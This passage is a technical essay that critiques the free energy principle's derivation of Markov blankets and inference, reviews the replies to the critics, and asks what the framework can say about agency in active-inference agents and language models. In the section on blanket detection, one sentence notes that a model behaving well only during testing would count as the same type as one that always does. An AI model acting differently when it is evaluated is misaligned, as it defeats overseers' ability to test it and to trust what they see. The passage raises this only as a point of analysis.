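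The equilibrium result follows because, if the energy is the sum of one term in internal and blanket states and another in blanket and external states, the density factorises once the blanket is fixed. Sparse coupling therefore gives a blanket most reliably at equilibrium, but the theory is meant for systems away from equilibrium. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, call blankets in living systems "highly unusual and restricted to particular cases". But both nonlinear models have only six variables, so neither tests the claim about large systems.

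### The average rate of change and the rate of change of an average

Even if a system meets all the conditions, the argument still needs a step from the average flow of the external states to the motion of the most likely external state, η(b). The average flow ⟨f_η⟩_b is the mean velocity of η over all the times when the blanket is in state b. The rate of change of η(b) is how fast the most likely external state moves as the blanket state changes.

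The two differ in the earlier rotation example, where the second variable plays the role of b. The variables are independent at steady state, so the most likely value of the first stays at 0 whatever b is, but its average flow given b is −2b. Similarly, runners going anticlockwise round a circular track all move left as they pass the top, but the average left-to-right position of the runners at the top is always the middle of the track.

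Aguilera and colleagues point out that Friston's monograph and the paper by Parr and colleagues use one symbol for both the average flow and the motion of the most likely states. The derivation needs both quantities, because the free energy gradient describes the average flow while the step through σ concerns the motion of the most likely states. Aguilera and colleagues do not object to σ itself, which exists in linear systems whenever certain blocks of the covariance matrix are invertible, with or without a Markov blanket.

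#### A gradient that is always zero

When Q has no cross terms, a stronger statement is possible. The external flow is then (Q_ηη − Γ_ηη)∇_ηℑ. Because p∇_ηℑ = −∇_ηp, averaging over η and μ with only the blanket fixed gives, for constant matrices,

⟨f_η⟩_b = −(Q_ηη − Γ_ηη) ∫ ∇_η p(η, μ | b) dη dμ = 0.

The integral vanishes, even for nonlinear flows, because the density falls to zero at large distances. The gradient of surprisal at the most likely external state is also zero, because that state is a maximum of the density. The theory's equation between average flow and gradient therefore holds in this case, but trivially, since both sides are zero.

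The same integral gives zero for the flow of internal states averaged over all their values, but it does not apply to an internal state held at a value other than its most likely one. In the chain with strengths of 1/2, the internal flow is −(μ − a/2), which is zero at μ = a/2 and points towards that value everywhere else. The free energy gradient can describe this return. Aguilera and colleagues cite simulations, including those of Da Costa and colleagues, in which the gradient describes the return from highly surprising states but not the circulation or the behaviour near the centre.

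#### The simulations and the spiral

To test the literal reading, Aguilera and colleagues built a variable that moves at exactly the average flow and compared it with the true η(b). They used two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, with couplings of ±0.1. In the symmetric chain, with a noise amplitude of 0.1, the artificial variable drifted like a random walk while the true one did not. They then tried the most favourable case, a ring in which the agent observes the environment without affecting it, and cut the noise amplitude to 0.001. The two variables still diverged. This is a severe test, because small errors always accumulate under integration. The result rules out using the average flow to predict a trajectory, but a weaker claim about direction at each moment could still be true.

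Their two-variable spiral is aimed at that weaker claim:

dη/dt = −η + 1.2b + ω_η, db/dt = −η − b + ω_b.

Without noise, the system spirals into the origin. At steady state, the best estimate of η is about 0.048b. The printed covariance matrix has its diagonal entries swapped, and the numbers here correct for that. When b = 1, the average flow of η is about +1.15, away from the origin, although the estimate shrinks on average at a rate of about 0.05. Here Q_ηb is 1.1, so banning all cross terms would exclude this system. Friston's weaker condition allows circulation between external and sensory states, so the example remains valid if b is a sensory state.

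### What the replies concede

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some minimal notes on notation and minima*, agree that the average of a flow is not in general the flow of the average. They blame an "unfortunate notational choice" in Parr and colleagues' paper, rewrite the equation with an explicit average, and say that the principle never depended on the literal reading. But Aguilera and colleagues show that the derivative of σ does not in general relate the average internal flow to the average external flow. The rewritten equation therefore needs a different mapping, and a unique one may not exist. When Q has no cross terms, both average flows are zero, so there is nothing to map.

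Ramstead and Sakthivadivel also deny that free energy gradients should describe external states at all. The gradients on the two sides of the blanket only need to share a minimum. For example, rotating every arrow by 90 degrees in a field that points at the origin produces a field that circles the origin, and both fields are zero there. They add that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way.

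In *Particular flows and attracting sets*, Heins (2022) accepts that the average internal flow does not generally follow free energy gradients at the most likely internal state, where those gradients are "trivially" zero. He therefore holds the external state fixed and asks where the internal and blanket states come to rest. In a system with one variable of each kind, solenoidal coupling between internal and blanket states leaves the resting points on the line of most likely internal states, but coupling between external and blanket states rotates them away from that line.

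This result holds because, without the external coupling, the flow of (b, μ) is an invertible matrix times the gradient of surprisal in those two directions, so the flow is zero only where the gradient is zero. Inference-like settling can therefore occur even when some cross terms of Q are present. In Heins's three-variable system, though, coupling between internal and blanket states also makes the external state act directly on the internal one, which the original form of sparse coupling forbids. Heins suspects that the result extends to the four-group case under Friston's weaker condition. The same algebra supports this for active and internal states when the sensory states are held fixed.

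Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls the critics' points mathematically correct but not fatal. The paper argues that linear systems settle on average to a fixed point, so they have no moving target to track, and the principle offers little insight into them "because linear systems are not interesting". Ramstead and colleagues, including Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the original critique, make the same argument and describe the analysis as covering one-dimensional systems. This is inaccurate, because the expansions allow any number of variables per group and the simulations have six. The claim about moving targets is true only of the overall mean, since the best estimate *given the blanket* moves whenever the blanket does, as in the spiral. Linear systems are also the standard setting for tracking a moving target. The Kalman filter, a textbook method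 of Bayesian inference, assumes a linear system.

### What later versions gain and give up

In *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2021) let Q vary with the state, which allows chaotic flow to coexist with a Gaussian steady state. They began with the Lorenz equations. Splitting the noiseless equations exactly gave a surprisal that does not correspond to any proper density, and noise of negative strength in places. So they fitted a substitute system with fixed noise and quadratic surprisal at 64 sample points. It kept the butterfly-shaped attractor, but its flow differs from the Lorenz flow in all three dimensions. They then coupled two Lorenz systems, made the same approximation, and found blankets in the resulting Gaussian density. In a follow-up, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues examined the original coupled equations and found none. The two results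 are compatible, because Friston and colleagues claimed a blanket only for the approximation.

A more radical change replaces probabilities of states with probabilities of whole paths. The version Ramstead and colleagues describe needs no steady state, so the argument no longer uses H and Q. This change does answer the objection about blankets. The probability of a path is a product over short time steps. Under sparse coupling with independent noise, each factor involves either (η, s, a) or (s, a, μ), never both η and μ. Given the full history of the blanket, the internal and external paths are therefore independent if their starting points are. In the system with couplings of 0.1, the small leak appears only because a snapshot of the blanket omits the past activity that influenced both sides.

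The path-based formulation reaches a much weaker conclusion. Given a sensory path, the most likely path of the active and internal states minimises an action, a quantity added up along the path. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that this "says nothing about the specific form of the flow". The path of least action is the one that follows the expected flow, and this is as true of the idle internal state in Biehl and colleagues' small system as of a brain. The belief is by definition the true conditional distribution, as in Friston and colleagues' exact reading.

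Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised 2025), present the steady-state version as a limit of the path version and defend the principle as a modelling tool. They say the resulting mechanics formalises a truism: "on average, systems will do what it is that they do on average". The counterexamples don't refute a truism of this kind, but a modeller must still supply a given system's equations of motion to predict what it will do.

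## What the framework can say about agency in AI systems

An engineer who builds an AI agent writes its equations, and so does not need a theory for identifying agents in nature. In active inference, the applied branch of Friston's programme, the engineer specifies how hidden states of the world produce observations and which observations the agent prefers, then builds a system that picks beliefs and actions to lower free energy under that model. Biehl and colleagues say their objections do not affect this work, because it assumes an agent instead of deriving one. An observer who asks whether given dynamics contain an agent does need the contested steps from flow to inference.

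### Active inference as engineering

Active inference agents usually plan by minimising *expected* free energy. This quantity is lower when a plan is more likely to bring preferred observations and when the agent would learn more from it.

*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent of this kind that learns simple video games from pixels. It groups the pixels into objects and models each object's motion as one of several linear patterns, such as falling or bouncing. When its existing components fit a new frame poorly, the agent adds one, and every 500 frames it tests whether some can be merged. The researchers compared it with two deep reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games of 10,000 steps each. By average score, the agent beat both in six games, tied with the better one in two and lost to both in two, although the paper reports parity or better in all ten. Removing the reward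 for learning, which a plain reward maximiser lacks, raised the average score in eight games, though most of these differences were no larger than the spread between runs.

Fujii and Murata (2025), in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, trained a robot arm to move coloured balls between a dish, a pot and a pan, and to open and close the pot. It succeeded in 70.7 per cent of 164 trials, against 24.4 per cent for a diffusion policy, a common way of imitating human demonstrations. On a simulated benchmark the scores were much closer, at 37.5 and 34.8. They also tested curiosity by closing the lid, so that the robot could not tell whether the pot held a ball. The researchers set the weight on the robot's goal by hand, and the robot opened the lid to look only when they made that weight a million times smaller.

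The field's test problems are still modest. *JAXbounce* (2026) offers a Pong-like game as a step beyond low-dimensional tasks. An agent that compares 300 plans of 100 steps each runs its model about 4.5 million times in a 150-step trial.

The game player and the robot use free energy as an objective for learning and planning. Neither uses a steady-state density over agent and environment, a matrix Q or a derived boundary. The gaps in Friston's argument therefore cannot affect these systems, and the systems' scores are not evidence for the argument. Alec Tschantz, who co-wrote the critique with Aguilera and colleagues, and Conor Heins, who replied to it, both worked on *AXIOM*.

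The decomposition appears in an engineering paper by de Vries (2026), *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, which reports no benchmarks. De Vries infers from the Markov blanket that external states do not act directly on internal and active ones. This does not follow, because Biehl and colleagues present a system that has a blanket but no sparse coupling. The error does not affect the engineering, since de Vries lets readers take the principle as given and skip the derivation. De Vries also writes that reading internal states as beliefs is "not forced by the dynamics themselves", and that in a synthetic agent the mapping from states to beliefs is a design decision.

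### Grading agency in a maze

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, propose a way to grade agency in AI systems of any design. Their measure is empowerment, the most information that a choice of action can transmit to the next observation.

Their example is an agent in a T-shaped maze, with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or look at a cue that reveals where the cheese is. At the start, left and right offer the same even odds, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit, which the researchers call intermediate agency. After it looks at the cue, its three actions lead to three different observations, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, which they call high agency. If it goes left or right first, it is stuck there and every later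 action brings the same observation, so its empowerment is 0 bits, which they call low agency. They conclude that as empowerment rises, governance must shift from external constraints to shaping the agent's preferences.

The same agent can get all three scores at different moments, so they measure its situation at least as much as its design. They also depend on how the researcher describes the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, which has 24 possible observations, empowerment is at its maximum before the agent looks at the cue. A thermostat whose two settings lead to distinguishable temperatures would score 1 bit, as much as the maze agent at the start. The proposal does not use blankets, steady states or the decomposition, and the maze is its only test.

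### Can a blanket pick out an agent?

Friston's theory identifies a thing by its Markov blanket, and contributors to AI alignment forums have argued over whether this can work for agents. The main objection starts from a model of the world with one variable for each place and time. A blanket is a fixed set of these variables. But an animal that turns towards a sound ends up in different places depending on what it hears, so no fixed set contains all of the animal and nothing else. Finding out where it went does not help, because a blanket is a property of the probability distribution before anyone observes the values. One could instead give the model a variable for the animal's state wherever it is, but writing such a model requires having already identified the animal.

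Defenders answer that the variables in a blanket need not correspond to fixed locations. Skin temperature, for example, is a legitimate random variable even though the skin moves. The critics partly accept this, but reply that such variables may no longer fit the original causal graph, which distinguishes an agent's inputs from its outputs.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, present an algorithm in which blankets can move. It gives each small element of a system a label (internal, boundary or external) that can change over time, except that no element can change directly from internal to external. It also fits a few large-scale variables for the object, its boundary and its environment, and allows no direct influence between object and environment. The algorithm relies on blankets over whole paths rather than at steady state,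 and it does not use the gradient and circulating parts of the flow.

They tried it on four simulated systems:

- In Newton's cradle, the row of hanging balls that pass on a swing, the most common solution labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly still ones as the environment. The boundary was the balls that briefly picked up speed in a collision, so most of the time no ball belonged to it. Another common solution made the still balls the boundary.
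- On a burning fuse, the algorithm followed the flame as a moving object. The flame's position, however, showed up in the environment's variable, while the internal variable tracked the release of heat.
- For the Lorenz system, it called the trajectory "object" near one wing of the butterfly and "environment" near the other.
- In a simulated cell, the researchers allowed for 11 objects and the algorithm used five, including separate ones for the early and late membrane.

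The flame result is notable because Friston argued in 2013 that a candle flame could not have a blanket. The algorithm also partly answers the objection about movement. It works out which elements currently belong to the object and which to its boundary, but it assumes from the start that both exist.

The approach also needs a way to choose among Markov blankets, because every element has its own at every moment. Beck and Ramstead write that they must "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself", and they add a preference for the simplest description of the whole system. The result is a method for finding objects, and none of its four test systems is an AI agent.

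They define two objects as the same type if the objects' boundaries behave alike in a given environment, whatever is inside. This is awkward for AI because, while both are being tested, a model that behaves well only during testing would be of the same type as one that always behaves well.

### A different criterion: consistent updating

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when it is consistent to treat a machine's states as beliefs. Martin Biehl is also the lead author of the critique of Friston. Their machine has a state μ, receives an input s and moves to a new state μ′, possibly at random. An interpretation has two parts. One is a map from each state to a belief q(h; μ) about some hidden variable h. The other is a model κ(h′, s | h), which gives the probability that the hidden variable changes from h to h′ and produces the input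 s. The interpretation is consistent if

q(h′; μ′) = Σₕ κ(h′, s | h) q(h; μ) / Σₕ,ₕ″ κ(h″, s | h) q(h; μ)

for every input the belief allows and every state the machine can then reach. The right-hand side is Bayes' rule, so the belief attached to the new state must be the correct update of the old one.

One of their examples is a machine that sees coin flips and stores only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. It can be interpreted as working out which of two biases the coin has. Suppose the chance of heads is either 2/3 or 1/3, equally likely at first. The odds in favour of 2/3 are then 2ᵈ to 1, so d = 2 is interpreted as a belief that the chance is 2/3, held with probability 0.8. If the two possible chances are instead 3/4 and 1/4, the odds in favour of 3/4 are 3ᵈ to 1, and the probability at d = 2 is 0.9. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the machine favours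 either.

This criterion requires no steady state and no Markov blanket. The belief may be false, since the real coin could be fair, but it must change correctly. A belief permanently centred on 10 could pass under Friston's 2013 lemma, whereas under this criterion a belief that never changes can pass only with a model in which the inputs carry no information about h.

The criterion also restricts noise. If noise can move the machine from any state to any other regardless of the input, the belief attached to the new state must be the right update for every input at once, which is possible only if the inputs are uninformative. Virgo and colleagues show this for machines with finitely many states. The same reasoning appears to rule out Friston's systems whenever noise acts on every internal state, unless one relaxes the criterion to allow approximate inference, which Virgo and colleagues leave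 to future work.

A machine that meets the definition is a reasoner but not necessarily an agent, because the definition does not cover action or goals. Biehl and Virgo later considered systems that can be interpreted as solving decision problems, in a paper cited by *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025).

### A language model as a test case

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) describe language models in terms of active inference. In their account, training on text corresponds to perception, and the model's outputs are the active states of its blanket. These outputs change the world when, for example, users carry out a plan the model wrote, and some of the changes return in later training data. They see this slow loop as the main difference from living agents. They expect that closing it would give models more self-awareness and a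 drive to make the world match their predictions.

Part of that loop has since closed, because a model that runs a program and reads the error message receives the result of its action within seconds, although its weights stay the same. The predicted drive does not follow from ordinary training on text, which scores each prediction against a passage that already exists and does not reward making later passages easier to predict. That drive is more plausible in a model whose training depends on the consequences of its outputs.

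*Predictive Minds* uses the theory's vocabulary but has no equations of motion, steady state or Helmholtz decomposition. Applying the theory itself to a language model used as an agent is difficult at each step.

A language model agent's weights stay constant while it works. The context, which is the text the model has read and written so far, changes, and so do the files, programs and people outside the model. The model computes its activations from the context, so they hold no separate memory. Text is made of discrete tokens, so surprisal over texts has no gradient and the formula f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ does not apply. A similar decomposition exists for processes that jump between discrete states, but it also assumes a steady state.

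Noise enters when the software randomly draws the next token from the probabilities the model assigns. This noise is not Gaussian, and it nearly vanishes when one token is almost certain. If the software always picks the most probable token, the only noise comes from users and tools.

A language-model agent's context grows at every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier state and has no steady-state distribution over contexts. If the model runs only on its own output and keeps just the latest n tokens, a steady state does exist, provided every token always has some chance of coming next. But with 50,000 possible tokens and n = 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contexts, and the steady state describes a model generating text endlessly with no outside input. If an agent stops when its task is done, its steady state is to have stopped. An operator who keeps restarting it with similar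 tasks may create a more interesting steady state, but that would describe the whole deployment, including the operator.

The natural candidate for a language model's Markov blanket is the text that passes between the model and the world. If the blanket is the whole transcript, the model's activations are independent of the world given the blanket, because the transcript determines them. But the same is true of any program that starts from a known state and keeps a log, such as a spelling checker. If the blanket is only the latest message in each direction, this independence fails, because the stored context and the outside world share an earlier history. The division into sensory and active states is also unstable. Kulveit and colleagues note that a model's output becomes part of its own "sensory" state, so a token can be active at one step and sensory at the next.

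The path-based version of the principle avoids the steady-state problem, but under it the agent would count as having the correct belief given the transcript, whether or not the model represents that belief.

The Bayesian-reasoner criterion suits discrete tokens better, but a language model meets it too easily. Because the context records every input, an analyst can assign each context the correct posterior for *any* chosen model of the world, and the result is always consistent. The same is true of a plain log file. A more informative test would fix the map from contexts to beliefs in advance, for instance by reading beliefs off the model's activations or answers, and then check whether those beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires.

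### The charge that everything qualifies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls the free energy principle an unfalsifiable tautology. It holds for anything that maintains itself, so whatever follows from it also follows directly from the fact that the thing maintains itself. Byrnes thinks a principle that applies equally to bacteria and human brains is a poor starting point for explaining brains. Under the theory, one can also say that a thermostat "predicts" a constant room temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. Byrnes finds it easier to treat the thermostat as a feedback loop, and warns that using "predicts" this way hides the difference between a thermostat and a computer that forecasts the weather.

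Leventov answers in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* that the generality is useful because nobody knows what design the first artificial general intelligence will have, so safety researchers need concepts that apply to any design. Leventov also cites DishBrain, an experiment based on active inference in which cultured neurons connected to a simulated game of Pong appeared to learn within five minutes. That result supports a specific hypothesis about neurons, but the principle would have held even if the cultures had learned nothing.

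Leventov's reply also concedes that the path-based principle concerns beliefs about the present, while an agent needs beliefs about the future it prefers. Leventov therefore treats active inference as "merely inspired by" the principle, not derived from it. On this view, the preferences that make something an agent are an added assumption, as they are for the engineers.

Beck and Ramstead defend the tautology as a good starting point for a definition. A definition can still be too broad for a given purpose, even though it cannot be false. Theirs includes a flame, which is reasonable for a definition of "thing" but too broad for one of "agent". Requiring an agent to compare possible futures and act on the comparison would exclude the flame. Whether a trained AI model meets this requirement depends on its internal computations and cannot be determined from its Markov blanket or the matrix Q.
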